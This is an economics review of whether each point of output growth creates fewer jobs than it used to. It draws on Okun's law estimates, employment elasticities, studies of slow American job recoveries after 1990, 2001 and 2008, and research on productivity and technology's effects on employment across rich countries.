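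## Does a percentage point of growth create fewer jobs than it used to?

Slower output growth explains the weak American hiring of 2000 to 2007 only if each percentage point of growth still created about as many jobs as before. Most studies of rich countries find no general weakening of this link, and several find that jobs or unemployment now respond more strongly to growth. The main contrary evidence is a study of American business cycles, which finds that employment responded less strongly after 1980.

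### Okun's law in two forms

The American economist Arthur Okun published his findings on output and unemployment in 1962. One version of his law uses changes from year to year:

change in unemployment rate = a + b × output growth

The slope b is negative because unemployment falls when output grows fast. Ball, Leigh and Loungani (2016), in *Okun's Law*, fit this equation to annual American data from 1948 to 2013 and get a = 1.32 and b = −0.40. With these estimates, unemployment falls by 0.7 percentage points in a year when output grows 5 percent, and rises by 0.9 points when output grows 1 percent. Unemployment stays the same when growth is 1.32 / 0.40, or 3.3 percent.

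This threshold equals labour force growth plus growth in output per worker, as Basu and Foley (2011) explain in *Dynamics of Output and Employment in the U.S. Economy*. The American automation commission used the same sum in 1966.

Okun's other version compares unemployment and output with their normal levels:

unemployment rate − natural rate = b × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds potential output, what the economy would produce if demand were normal. In a slump the gap is negative. If output is 2 percent below potential and b is −0.4, unemployment is 0.8 points above its natural rate.

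The two versions agree if the natural rate is constant and potential output grows at a steady pace. Then a = −b × trend growth, so the threshold equals trend growth. If trend growth drops from 3.3 to 2 percent a year and the slope stays at −0.40, a drops from 1.32 to 0.80, and growth of 2 percent is enough to keep unemployment steady. An economist still using the old equation would expect unemployment to rise by about half a point a year at that growth rate. When it didn't, they might decide that Okun's law had broken down, although an extra point of growth still lowered unemployment by as much as before.

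Okun's law links output to unemployment through employment, and Ball and colleagues estimate the two steps separately for the United States. When output is 1 percent further above trend, employment is about 0.67 percent further above its trend. When employment is 1 percent higher, the unemployment rate is about 0.73 points lower. Together, these estimates imply that an extra 1 percent of output relative to trend lowers the unemployment rate by about 0.49 points. Employment rises less than output because firms meet some of the extra demand with longer hours and harder work. Unemployment falls less than employment rises because some of the people hired were not looking for work before.

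Unemployment can therefore depart from Okun's law while the link between output and jobs holds. Between late 2011 and late 2014, American output fell about two points further below its path from before the 2008 crisis, but the unemployment rate moved almost three points closer to its pre-crisis level. Employment got no closer to its pre-crisis path. Unemployment fell because the participation rate had dropped from 66 to 63 percent since 2008.

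### Has Okun's law changed?

Okun estimated that an extra 1 percent of output lowers unemployment by about 0.3 points, while modern estimates are 0.4 or 0.5. Ball and colleagues trace the difference to Okun's equation rather than to a change in the economy. His quarterly version counted only the effect of growth within the same quarter. It gives a fall of 0.31 points for data up to 1960 and 0.29 for data up to 2013. Adding growth in the two previous quarters raises the estimate to 0.44 for both sets of data.

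Ball and colleagues do find some change within the period. In quarterly data on gaps, the American slope was −0.48 before 1984 and −0.62 afterwards. When they estimate the date of the break from the data, the slope goes from −0.48 before mid-2003 to −0.78 afterwards. Both changes are statistically significant, and in both cases unemployment becomes more sensitive to output. But allowing for them makes the equation only slightly more accurate. The 2003 break raises the share of the variation in unemployment that the equation explains from 87 to 89 percent. The period after mid-2003 is also short and includes the 2008 crisis, when unemployment rose 5.5 points in three years rather than the 4.3 points a constant law would have predicted.

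For 20 rich countries between 1980 and 2013, the average slope is −0.40. It ranges from −0.13 in Austria to −0.82 in Spain, where about a third of employees had temporary contracts and were easy to dismiss. In Japan, where large firms avoid layoffs, it is −0.17.

The results for these countries give some support to the idea that the link has weakened. The average slope flattened from −0.44 in 1980–1996 to −0.34 in 1997–2013. But the change was statistically significant in only seven countries, and in two of those, including Japan, the slope got steeper. The estimated breaks also range from 1985 in Canada to 2008 in Germany and France. If one technology had weakened the link everywhere, the dates would probably be closer together.

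If growth gradually stopped bringing jobs, these tests would hardly show it. Ball and colleagues estimate the natural rate and potential output with the Hodrick–Prescott filter, the smoothing tool that Škare and Škare used. The filter would treat much of the change as a shift in the trends, leaving little of it in the gaps. A stable slope is therefore good evidence that booms still reduce unemployment, but weak evidence about how many jobs come with steady growth over decades.

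In the recessions of 2008–09, countries with larger falls in output did not have larger rises in unemployment, which seemed to contradict Okun's law. Part of the explanation is that some recessions lasted longer. Suppose output falls 4 percent in two countries, over two quarters in one and six in the other, and both have the American slope and threshold. Unemployment rises 2.3 points in the country with the short recession and 3.6 in the other, because potential output keeps growing during a recession and actual output has longer to fall behind it. After allowing for the length of each recession and each country's usual slope, Ball and colleagues can account for about three quarters of the differences in unemployment. Germany remains an exception. Its unemployment should have risen 2 points but fell 0.3, which many economists attribute to subsidies for firms that cut hours and kept their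 staff.

Ball extended the work to 71 countries, 42 of them developing, in *Does One Law Fit All?* (2016). In this wider group, the slope is related to average unemployment and the share of services in the economy, but not consistently to the flexibility of labour and product markets.

### Studies that find a break

Kitov (2011), in *Okun's law revisited*, finds breaks in the relationship between growth in GDP per head and unemployment in six countries, most of them in the mid-1980s. In Canada, the growth in GDP per head needed to keep unemployment steady fell from 3.1 percent a year before 1985 to 1.2 percent afterwards. The effect of each extra point of growth on unemployment did not change.

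For the United States, Kitov fitted lines by eye and found that the slope steepened from −0.42 to −0.62 in the mid-1980s. *Employment, unemployment and real economic growth* (Kitov and Kitov, 2011) used a standard statistical method and found a smaller change, from −0.41 to −0.47, with the break in 1979.

They also estimated how much the employment rate, here the share of adults in work, rises when GDP per head grows 1 percent:

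| Country | Year of break | Before, in points | After, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1983 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| United Kingdom | 1983 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Canada | 1984 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| France | 1994 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Australia | 1983 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Japan | 1978 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

If the link had weakened as Compagnucci and colleagues describe, the numbers in the table should have fallen after the break, but only Australia's did. The table is not strong evidence of a stronger link either, because Kitov and Kitov fitted levels instead of growth rates, as Škare and Škare did, and chose the break years that gave the best fit.

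### After the pandemic

The Cleveland Fed's *Reconciling Recent Strong Output Growth with Rising Unemployment* (2026) estimates a slope of −0.067 for the United States from 1948 to mid-2022. The slope looks small because the equation uses annualized quarterly growth, which is about four times the actual growth in the quarter. Multiplied by four, the slope is −0.27, close to the −0.29 that Ball and colleagues found in quarterly data.

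From the third quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, the slope was +0.036, so faster growth seemed to go with rising unemployment. Thirteen quarters are too few to take this at face value. Three-year slopes often come close to zero in expansions, though some recent ones are the highest on record. When the Cleveland Fed's economists added growth and unemployment changes from the two previous quarters to the equation, it predicted recent unemployment about as well as usual. For instance, weak output in early 2025 helps explain the rise in unemployment later that year.

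### How to measure the employment elasticity of growth

Okun's law can hide changes in the number of jobs, because unemployment also depends on how many people look for work. The employment elasticity of growth, the percentage change in employment that goes with a 1 percent change in output, avoids this problem.

The simplest way to calculate it is to divide employment growth by output growth, but this ratio is misleading. Glyn, in *Unemployment and inequality*, gives British figures that show why. From 1985 to 1988, output grew 4.7 percent a year and employment grew 2 percent, a ratio of 0.43. From 1990 to 1992, output fell 1.4 percent a year and employment fell 3 percent, a ratio of 2.1. It would be odd to conclude that British growth had become five times as good at creating jobs. A line through both periods fits them with one rule:

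employment growth = −1.85 + 0.82 × output growth

The slope, 0.82, is a better measure of elasticity than the ratio of employment growth to output growth. The constant is negative because output per worker tends to rise even when output does not. By this rule, employment is steady when output grows about 2.3 percent a year, and grows 0.6 percent when output grows 3 percent. The ratio is then only 0.2, although each extra point of output growth still adds 0.82 percent to employment.

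The Levy Economics Institute's *Employment Recovery(?) After the Great Recession* (2013) calculates the US ratio of employment growth to output growth from one business-cycle peak to the next. It falls from 0.81 in 1973–1979 to 0.52 in 1979–1990 and about 0.36 in the next two cycles. The ratio for 2007–2012 is −0.73, because output had only just passed its old peak while employment was still about three million below its own. That figure is not very meaningful, since it comes from dividing by such a small amount of growth.

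The earlier drop is real, but it doesn't necessarily mean that extra growth adds fewer jobs. American output grew about as fast in the 1980s and 1990s as in the 1970s, but in the 1970s the labour force was growing unusually fast and productivity was growing slowly. Changes in these trends can lower the constant without changing the slope.

The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, has used employment elasticities to examine whether growth in the G20 economies brought fewer jobs after the 2008 crisis. The same caution applies here, because slower growth would have lowered a simple ratio of job growth to output growth even if an extra point of growth added as many jobs as before.

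The constant can also reflect a country's laws. *Labour Market Institutions and the Employment Intensity of Output Growth* (2007) compares 17 OECD countries from 1971 to 2002. Countries with stricter protection against dismissal needed faster growth to keep employment from falling. Ball and colleagues found no relationship between job protection and the slope of Okun's law.

Two studies can also disagree about how much employment rises with a point of growth merely because they measure growth over different periods. In *Employment, Productivity and the Business Cycle*, Mason finds that in post-war American data an extra point of growth goes with 0.5 percent more jobs over one quarter and 0.75 percent more over two years. The figure is higher over two years because firms wait to see whether higher sales will last before they hire.

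### Rich countries before and after 1973

*The Employment Intensity of Economic Growth in the G-7 Countries* (Padalino and Vivarelli, 1997) compares 1960–1973 with 1980–1994 and finds some signs of a weaker short-term link between growth and jobs in manufacturing, but no general weakening across the whole economy. Later estimates for 20 OECD countries from 1960 to 2014 show that the long-run response of employment to growth has been stable, while the short-run response has risen.

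Boltho and Glyn (1995), in *Can Macroeconomic Policies Raise Employment?*, compared the period from 1982 to 1993 with the previous business cycle to see whether countries whose output growth sped up also created jobs faster. Employment growth rose by nearly one percentage point for each extra point of annual output growth. Comparing each country with its own past removes the effect of lasting national differences, such as Japan's reluctance to lay people off.

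The result doesn't show whether faster output growth raises employment growth or the reverse. If a country's workforce grows faster, for example because more women take jobs, its output will grow faster too. But the result counts against the claim that growth after 1980 mostly raised productivity rather than employment. Output growth is the sum of employment growth and productivity growth, so a slope near 1 for employment means that an extra point of output growth came with almost no extra productivity growth.

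*The Employment Intensity of Growth in Europe* reports that the link between growth and unemployment over the business cycle was stable in the 1990s, and that the results depend strongly on the labour-market measure used.

### Basu and Foley's American cycles

Basu and Foley provide the best evidence that the American link weakened. They split the years from 1948 to 2007 into nine business cycles and, for each one, estimated how employment growth responded to output growth in the same quarter and the two before it. The sum of the three effects is what they call the long-run response:

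| Business cycle | Long-run response of employment |
| --- | --- |
| 1948–1953 | 0.73 |
| 1953–1957 | 0.74 |
| 1957–1960 | 0.80 |
| 1960–1969 | 0.65 |
| 1969–1973 | 0.64 |
| 1973–1980 | 0.80 |
| 1980–1990 | 0.66 |
| 1990–2001 | 0.61 |
| 2001–2007 | 0.42 |

The response fell in each of the three cycles after 1980, but it did not fall steadily before then. The first eight estimates all lie between 0.61 and 0.80. Only the last, for 2001–2007, is clearly lower, so the case for a lasting decline depends heavily on a single seven-year cycle. Basu and Foley report that the fall from 1973–1980 to 2001–2007 is statistically significant, but that test compares one of the two highest estimates with the lowest.

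Part of the problem may also lie in the output figures. Statisticians can count the cars a factory makes but have no similar count for a bank, so they infer much of finance's output from the industry's income. Higher income in finance can then raise measured output without creating much demand for workers. Basu and Foley built an index from industries whose output can be measured independently. It grew 2.6 percent a year from 1948 to 2008, compared with 3.3 percent for GDP, and followed employment more closely than GDP did.

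Mismeasurement can't fully explain the weaker response, since the response also fell in goods-producing industries such as manufacturing and construction. Basu and Foley hypothesise that American firms moved low-paid production abroad. They doubt that the growing use of temporary workers was responsible. Across 54 industries, the share of temporary workers explained less than 9 percent of the differences in the long-run response.

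Basu and Foley's result is hard to reconcile with the steeper Okun slope that Ball and colleagues found after 2003. One reason for the difference may be that most of the data behind the steeper slope come from the 2008 crisis and its aftermath, which lie outside Basu and Foley's last full cycle. Another possible reason is that Basu and Foley's "long run" lasts only three quarters, so their estimate would have fallen if firms had become slower to hire, even if growth eventually brought just as many jobs.

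### Job growth with little output growth

Europe has also had a period when each point of growth came with more jobs than before. Glyn reports that output growth in the OECD halved after 1973, but employment in the European Union grew 0.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1990, up from 0.3 percent in 1960–1973. Productivity growth in OECD businesses fell from 4.6 percent a year to 1.7, so slower growth mostly meant smaller gains in output per worker. Maddison's figures for Western Europe instead show employment growth falling after 1973, probably partly because they also cover the 1950s and the weak 1990s.

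Employment in Europe grew more slowly than the working-age population. Between 1973 and 1997, the share of working-age people with jobs fell 2.9 percentage points in the European Union and rose 10.5 points in the United States. European industry cut 13 percent of its jobs in the early 1980s. Services added about as many jobs as industry lost, but many went to women entering the labour force, and many of the men who had worked in industry stayed out of work.

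The euro area had a more extreme case after the pandemic. In 2023, its output grew by about half a percent and employment by more than 1 percent, so output per worker fell. Dividing employment growth by output growth gives an elasticity above 2, but an extra point of growth was unlikely to add 2 percent to employment. More plausibly, the constant in the employment equation had risen for a time because firms were hiring for reasons other than current sales.

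## Why did jobs return so slowly after the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2008?

Basu and Foley find the weakest link between output and employment in the 2001–2007 cycle, which began with almost two years of falling employment. The recoveries that began in 1991 and 2009 were also slow to bring jobs. The table compares them with the recoveries just before and after. Its figures are approximate and use the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of payroll jobs and the recession dates of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research body.

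| Recession | Fall in jobs | Months from end of recession until jobs began a steady rise | Months from job peak until jobs regained it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1981–82 | 3% | 1 | 28 |
| 1990–91 | 1.5% | 11 | 32 |
| 2001 | 2% | 21 | 47 |
| 2007–09 | 6% | 8 | 76 |
| 2020 | 14% | 0 | 28 |

After each of the seven recessions between 1948 and 1980, employment returned to its previous peak within about two years. It took much longer after 2007, partly because the country had lost so many jobs. But the size of the losses cannot explain the slow recovery after the 1990–91 recession, when employers had cut only half as large a share of jobs as in 1981–82 and still took longer to restore them.

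The job count also makes recoveries look better than they were, because the population keeps growing. The share of American adults with a job peaked at 63.4 percent in December 2006, according to *A New Interpretation of U.S. Productivity Growth Dynamics, 1950-2023* (Gordon and Sayed, 2024). It fell to a low of 58.2 percent in July 2011, two years after the recession ended.

### Output recovered slowly too

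The phrase "jobless recovery" suggests that output recovered as usual and only hiring lagged. *Slow Recoveries* (Galí, Smets and Wouters, 2012) tests this against the 11 American recoveries between the Second World War and 2009. The table gives average total growth, in percent, from the low point of each recession.

| | Recoveries before 1990 | Recoveries since 1990 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDP, first year | 7.6 | 2.6 |
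| Employment, first year | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| GDP per worker, first year | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| GDP, first two years | 12.5 | 5.6 |
| GDP per worker, first two years | 7.0 | 4.8 |

GDP per worker grew more slowly in the recent recoveries than in earlier ones. It should have grown faster if firms had learned to meet rising demand without hiring. Galí and his co-authors therefore call these recoveries slow rather than jobless.

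The averages for recoveries before and after 1990 also fit the usual link between output and jobs. In the first year of recovery, GDP growth was 5 percentage points lower after 1990 and employment growth was 2.6 points lower. Job growth therefore fell by about half a point for each point of lost output growth, which is at the lower end of Mason's estimates for the whole post-war period. A line through the two first-year averages implies that GDP must grow by about 2.8 percent to keep employment steady, slightly more than it grew in the later recoveries.

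Galí and his co-authors also tested whether Okun's law had changed. In quarterly data from 1948 to 2011, an extra point of growth lowered unemployment by 0.27 points before 1990 and by 0.31 points afterwards. Given the margin of error, the link between growth and unemployment could have weakened only slightly. But the test covers every quarter, so it could miss a change confined to the first year or two of a recovery. The figures for GDP per worker are better evidence of whether early recoveries changed.

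The depth of the recessions does not seem to explain why the later recoveries were weaker, since average output losses were almost the same in the two periods, at 1.85 and 1.92 percent. Galí and colleagues used a model of the American economy that divides each movement in output among eight kinds of surprise. Demand, especially for investment, raised growth in the early recoveries and lowered it in the later ones. Most of the difference came from events during the recoveries rather than from the after-effects of the recessions. Wages that were slow to fall and interest rates too close to zero for the Federal Reserve to cut much further also seem to have held back growth after 2009.

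This model identifies causes from how output, prices and wages move together. If people cut their spending because they could not find work, the model might count the result as weak demand. The simple averages are therefore stronger evidence of the pattern than this model is of its causes.

Output per hour grew 4.2 percent a year from 2002 to mid-2004, up from 2.5 percent in 1996–2001, according to Labonte (2004), *Is High Productivity Growth Compatible With Employment Growth?* Many commentators blamed this surge for the lack of jobs, but Labonte, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, blamed weak demand. Faster productivity growth raises the output growth needed to keep unemployment steady. By Labonte's figures, output grew only 2.1 percent a year in the first six quarters after the 2001 recession, less than even the 2.5 percent needed before the mid-1990s.

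Labonte also found almost no correlation (−0.01) between annual productivity growth and employment growth from 1948 to 2003. This counts against the idea that productivity gains usually reduce employment, but they could still have done so for a year or two after 2001. Galí's earlier studies of technology shocks would predict such a temporary fall in hours worked.

### Did the lost jobs move to other industries?

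In 2003, before hiring had picked up, the New York Fed economists Groshen and Potter proposed in *Has Structural Change Contributed to a Jobless Recovery?* that the 2001 recession had permanently moved work between industries. They begin by distinguishing temporary layoffs from permanent ones. A car plant that sends workers home until orders return can recall them in a week. If the plant closes, its workers must search for new employers, and those employers must decide to expand, create positions and find people to fill them, which takes longer and carries more risk.

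In the four pre-1990 recessions studied, temporary layoffs added a good deal to unemployment, then fell sharply once output began to recover. In 1990–91 and 2001, temporary layoffs hardly rose.

They also followed about 70 industries through each recession and the first year of recovery. If an industry lost jobs in the recession and regained them afterwards, as steelmakers and other metal producers did in the early 1980s, they called the change cyclical. If it kept losing jobs, as the railways did, or kept gaining them, as stockbrokers did, they called the change structural. Industries with structural changes held 51 percent of jobs in the recessions of the mid-1970s and early 1980s, 57 percent in 1990–91 and 79 percent in 2001.

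The jump to 79 percent partly reflects the jobless recovery itself, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. If every industry lost 2 percent of its jobs in a recession and another 0.5 percent in the following year because customers were still not spending, the test would classify all employment as structural, although no work had moved between industries. The modest 57 percent for 1990–91 is also a problem for the structural explanation, since that recession led to a jobless recovery too. The Chicago Fed's *Can Sectoral Labor Reallocation Explain the Jobless Recovery?* (2003) concluded that shifts between broad industry groups were not an adequate explanation.

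The evidence on layoffs is stronger. A firm that has cut its ties with its workers needs longer to rebuild, even if it stays in the same business. Groshen and Potter suggest several reasons why firms changed their habits:

- Union contracts, which often require temporary layoffs when work is slack, covered 34 percent of private workers outside farming in 1956 and 9.4 percent in 2002.
- Changes to unemployment insurance in the 1980s made frequent layoffs more expensive for the firms responsible.
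- Firms could hire agency staff for busy periods. Jobs in that industry grew from 214,000 in 1972 to almost 4 million in 2000.

Overinvestment in the 1990s may also have slowed the return of jobs after the 2001 recession. Of the 18 industries that grew fastest in the 1990s, seven lost jobs both during the recession and after it. Uncertainty about the approaching war in Iraq and accounting scandals at large companies may have held back hiring as well. Hiring and layoffs both fell slightly in 2002, which fits this explanation better than a wave of job cuts. Employment was shrinking mainly because firms were creating too few jobs.

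### Did recessions eliminate routine work?

Routine jobs follow set procedures, such as assembling parts or keeping accounts, so machines and software can take them over more easily than other jobs. Most are in the middle of the pay range, and their share of American employment has shrunk for decades. Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, report that essentially all of this decline came during economic downturns. They also find that the lack of recovery in routine jobs accounts for the jobless recoveries in total employment.

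A slow change in technology could have sudden effects on employment. A firm might put off replacing its clerks while business is good, then do it in a recession, when it has to cut costs anyway. The clerks then need time to find a different kind of work, and employment stays low until they do.

The result shows where the missing jobs were, but it does not prove that technology removed them. Factories and building sites employ many routine workers, and both were also losing jobs for other reasons. Chinese imports were closing American factories in the early 2000s, and construction employment fell almost 30 percent between 2006 and the end of 2009 as the housing boom collapsed.

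Data from other rich countries can help test whether technology slowed the return of jobs, because those countries adopted much the same technology and also lost middle-paid jobs. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, studied 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011, using data on 28 industries. They compared growth in hours worked in the two years after each recession with growth in normal years, to see whether the shortfall grew after 1985.

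Across the 17 countries, employment did not clearly recover more slowly from recessions after 1986. Before then, hours grew 1.95 points more slowly in the first year after a recession than in normal years. Afterwards the gap was 2.24 points, an increase well within the margin of error. Output did recover more slowly, as in the United States, with the shortfall in GDP growth widening by a statistically significant 1.1 points.

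They then compared industries. If technology caused jobless recoveries, industries with more routine work should have recovered more slowly after 1985 than before. The table shows the change between the two periods in hours growth during the first year of recovery, for an industry whose work was one standard deviation more routine than average.

| | Change in hours growth, in points | Standard error |
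| --- | --- | --- |
| All 17 countries | −0.27 | 0.30 |
| United States only | −2.01 | 0.77 |

The American figure supports Jaimovich and Siu, but the figure for all the countries is too small to distinguish from zero. Jobs also did not return more slowly than before in industries whose work robots could do, or among workers with a middle level of education. A measure based on computers and communications equipment gave some sign of slower hiring, but only in the first year.

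Graetz and Michaels conclude that technology is unlikely to cause jobless recoveries outside the United States. This is good evidence against the idea that computers alone are responsible, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a slowdown of about a point in the first year. The American result is also limited, because the industry data begin in 1977 and so the earlier pattern rests on the recessions of the early 1980s. Even in the United States, they found no sign that middle-educated workers in routine industries had fared especially badly in recent recessions.

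Technology may still matter in combination with something specific to the United States. Graetz and Michaels mention that American firms use information technology differently, and that longer unemployment benefits may have made workers slower to accept jobs. They also cite a 2015 working paper by David Berger that links jobless recoveries to the decline of unions. In his account, firms now replace or drop workers during recessions whom they would once have kept.

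### Why productivity stopped falling in recessions

Firms used to keep surplus staff through a slump to avoid the cost of firing and rehiring skilled people, a practice economists call labour hoarding. This is why output per hour fell in recessions. If Berger is right and firms now drop surplus workers at once, productivity should hold up in recessions.

American productivity followed output less closely after 1983. In *Why Have the Dynamics of Labor Productivity Changed?* (2010), Van Zandweghe found that the correlation between output and output per hour, both measured as deviations from trend, fell from 0.64 in 1948–83 to −0.03 from 1984 to mid-2010. The correlation between their growth rates fell less, from 0.75 to 0.47. Productivity weakened slightly in the severe recession of 1981–82, but in the recession that began in late 2007, output per hour rose at a rate of 1.7 percent a year while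 output fell at a rate of 4.3 percent.

Van Zandweghe estimates that technology shocks, which move output and productivity in the same direction, caused about half of the variation in productivity growth both before and after 1984. This counts against the explanation that such shocks had become less important. The effect of demand, however, changed. Before 1984, a surge in demand raised both productivity and employment, but afterwards it raised employment and slightly lowered productivity. Less labour hoarding would explain this change, though nobody can directly measure how hard people work across a whole economy.

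Gordon and Sayed cite a similar explanation by Jordi Galí and Thijs van Rens (2021), who use a model in which hiring has become easier and cheaper. Firms then adjust staff more readily to demand, so productivity no longer rises and falls with output.

Cheaper hiring explains why firms cut more jobs in recessions, but it should also make them hire faster when sales pick up, which is the opposite of a jobless recovery. Van Zandweghe suggests that a firm that can hire quickly has less reason to hire early and can wait to see whether the recovery lasts.

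Jobless recoveries also cannot explain why the link between output and productivity weakened. When output rises while employment falls, productivity rises too, which strengthens the correlation. The weaker correlation must come from the rest of the cycle, when firms adjusted employment more aggressively than they used to.

### Excess layoffs and slow rehiring

Gordon and Sayed doubt that the old pattern ever vanished completely. In their account, changes in demand change output, and hours follow with a delay because hiring and firing are expensive. Output per hour therefore rises when output jumps, then falls back over the following quarters as hours catch up.

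They estimated how hours in American business respond to output over five quarters, after removing the trend from both. The table shows how much hours rise when output rises 1 percent. The last column shows the rest of the gain, which is higher productivity.

| Period | Hours, same quarter | Hours, next four quarters | Productivity after five quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950–85 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
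| 1986–2006 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 2007–19 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

Productivity clearly rose and fell with the business cycle in 1950–85. The estimated link was 0.28 in that period and 0.21 in 1986–2006. The later estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the drop was small enough that Gordon and Sayed think earlier studies exaggerated the change. After 2007 productivity again moved strongly with the cycle, except during the recession itself.

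They argue that firms adjust hours fully only when they expect a change in sales to last. Between 1986 and 2006, output was less than half as volatile as before, so hours had time to catch up. In 2010–19, growth in one quarter did not help predict growth in the next. In 2016, for example, output grew at annual rates of 2.7, −0.6, 3.2 and 2.5 percent in successive quarters. Firms mostly did not adjust hours to such swings, so productivity moved with output.

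The middle row may help to explain why jobs returned slowly in the recoveries of 1991 and 2001. In 1950–85, almost two thirds of the response of hours worked to a change in output came in the same quarter, compared with less than half in 1986–2006. The total response was no weaker, so growth eventually brought as much work as before, but more of it came after a delay.

Hours normally fall by less than output in a recession, but in 2008–09 they fell by more than 1.2 percent for each 1 percent fall in output relative to trend. During 2009, output fell 2.5 percent relative to its trend, hours fell 6.7 percent, and productivity grew 6.6 percent. Gordon and Sayed call these cuts "excess layoffs" and think firms panicked after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008.

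Manufacturing, construction and finance produced the whole 2009 surge in productivity. In 2008, productivity fell 3.5 percent in manufacturing, 0.5 percent in construction and 4.5 percent in finance. In 2009, it rose 10.2 percent in both manufacturing and construction, and 14.6 percent in finance. In the rest of the economy, productivity growth fell from 1.9 to 1.5 percent.

Firms then gradually rebuilt their workforces. The extra hiring raised hours faster than output growth alone would have, which held down productivity growth. Gordon and Sayed calculate that without the excess layoffs and the rehiring, productivity would have fallen 0.5 percent a year in 2008–09 instead of growing 3.5 percent, and would have grown 1.9 percent a year in 2010–19 instead of 1.1. The two corrections are about the same size, since 4 points a year for two years and 0.8 points a year for ten years both come to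 about 8 percent of hours worked.

If this is right, growth in the 2010s brought more work than usual, and the jobless recovery and the decade of poor productivity growth were part of the same event. Gordon and Sayed's explanation therefore differs from Berger's. If firms had used the recession to get rid of people they no longer needed, as Berger argues, they would have had no reason to replace them, and the productivity gain would have lasted.

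The figure of 1.9 percent depends heavily on their modelling assumptions that rehiring exactly reversed the excess layoffs and took ten years, with the most in the first quarters and steadily less later. This version of the model fitted the data best of the seven they tried, but any other force that depressed productivity growth early in the decade and then faded would produce the same pattern. They also estimate that trend growth in total factor productivity slowed from 1.35 percent a year in 1996–2004 to 0.42 percent in 2010–16 and 0.18 percent in 2017–19, so rehiring was probably not the only reason for the decade's weak productivity growth.

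A version of the model fitted only to data up to 2016 predicted productivity growth of 1.75 percent a year for 2017–19, close to the actual 1.84 percent.

The model also fits the pandemic. Business productivity seemed to grow at an annual rate of about 17 percent in the second quarter of 2020, mostly because restaurants, hotels and other businesses with low output per hour had closed. With each industry's weight held constant, the rate was 2.8 percent. But over 2020 as a whole, firms again cut hours by more than the fall in output would normally imply. In the two years after the third quarter of 2020, hours grew 4.3 percent a year and output 3.6 percent, so productivity fell. The model predicts average productivity growth of 1.24 percent a year for 2020–23, close to the actual 1.20 percent.

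Gordon and Sayed had to assume that rehiring took two years after the 2020 recession instead of ten, and their model does not explain why. Groshen and Potter's distinction between temporary and permanent layoffs offers one possible explanation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 18 million of the 23 million unemployed Americans as on temporary layoff in April 2020, and many employers could recall them without creating new positions. But GDP also regained its earlier peak by the middle of 2021, so the fast return of jobs fits the account of Galí and his co-authors just as well.

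## Did information technology weaken the link?

If computers weakened the link between growth and jobs, industries that became more productive should have shed more workers after 1980 than before, or other industries should have stopped hiring enough people to replace the lost jobs. National figures can't show either, because they combine industries that use a lot of technology with industries that use little. Studies of separate industries and local areas mostly find that technology moved jobs around and reduced workers' share of income, with little sign that it cut total employment. The clearest evidence of net losses comes from American areas that adopted industrial robots, where the effect is small.

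### Jobs lost in one industry and gained in others

In 2017 Autor and Salomons published one of the broadest tests. They used EU KLEMS, a database of output and work by industry, for 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. They kept 28 of its 32 industries, leaving out farming, public administration, household staff and international bodies, and measured productivity as output per worker.

For whole countries, a 10 percent rise in output per worker goes with about 0.8 percent fewer jobs in the same year. Employment then grows by 1.5, 0.6 and 0.6 percent in the next three years, which leaves a net gain of about 1.9 percent. Pissarides and Vallanti also found a brief fall followed by a larger rise. But this estimate leaves out one term of the growth identity, so the objection by Felipe and colleagues applies to it.

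The industry figures are more informative. When output per worker rises 10 percent in one industry, that industry's employment falls by about 2.5 percent. If sales had not changed, employment would have fallen by about 10 percent, so the industry must have sold roughly 7.5 percent more. When output per worker rises 10 percent in all the other industries, employment in the industry rises by about 3.5 percent over four years. This spillover doesn't follow from the identity, which doesn't link productivity in banking to jobs in hotels.

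If every industry became 10 percent more productive at once, the two effects together would raise total employment by about 1 percent. The margin of error is so wide that the true effect could easily be zero or slightly negative.

The effects vary by sector. The table shows what happens to employment, in percent, when output per worker in a sector rises 10 percent.

| Sector | Same industry | Other industries |
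| --- | --- | --- |
| Mining, utilities and construction | −3.2 | +0.1 |
| Manufacturing | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Education and health | −3.6 | +0.9 |
| Shops, transport, hotels and similar services | −3.5 | +1.7 |
| Telecoms, finance and business services | −2.3 | +0.7 |

The columns apply to different numbers of people, so their percentages can't simply be added. Shops, transport and hotels employ 30 to 40 percent of workers, so a loss of 3.5 percent of their jobs is a little over 1 percent of all jobs, less than the 1.7 percent gained elsewhere. The spillovers from manufacturing and from mining, utilities and construction are too small to distinguish from zero.

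Autor and Salomons estimate that from 1970 to 2007, productivity growth cut employment by more than 15 percent through losses in the industries where it happened, but added more than 20 percent through spillovers. The net gain was a few percent in more than three decades. Population growth mattered far more, since employment rose almost exactly in proportion to population. They acknowledge that this is nearly self-evident, because bigger countries have more jobs. Their estimates of the effect of productivity hardly change when they use the employment rate instead of the number of jobs.

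Productivity growth did change which workers employers wanted. It moved work from manufacturing to services, which employ more people with degrees, so the estimated gains went mainly to highly educated workers.

### Did the balance change after the 1970s?

The study also estimates the effects separately for each decade. The first three columns of figures below show the percentage change in employment when output per worker rises 1 percent, and the third is the sum of the first two. The last column gives the total that Autor and Salomons report.

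| Decade | Same industry | Spillover from other industries | Sum | Reported total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970s | −0.15 | +0.57 | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| 1980s | −0.32 | +0.21 | −0.11 | +0.06 |
| 1990s | −0.26 | +0.42 | +0.17 | +0.27 |
| 2000s | −0.30 | +0.09 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

The reported totals for the last three decades don't equal the sums of the same-industry and spillover figures. Adding the 1970s same-industry figure, −0.15, to every decade's spillover reproduces the totals exactly, so the difference looks like a slip in the June 2017 version. The corrected sums still support Autor and Salomons' conclusion that the link was weakest in the 2000s, but they make the 1970s look more exceptional, because the effect was clearly positive in that decade and has averaged about zero since.

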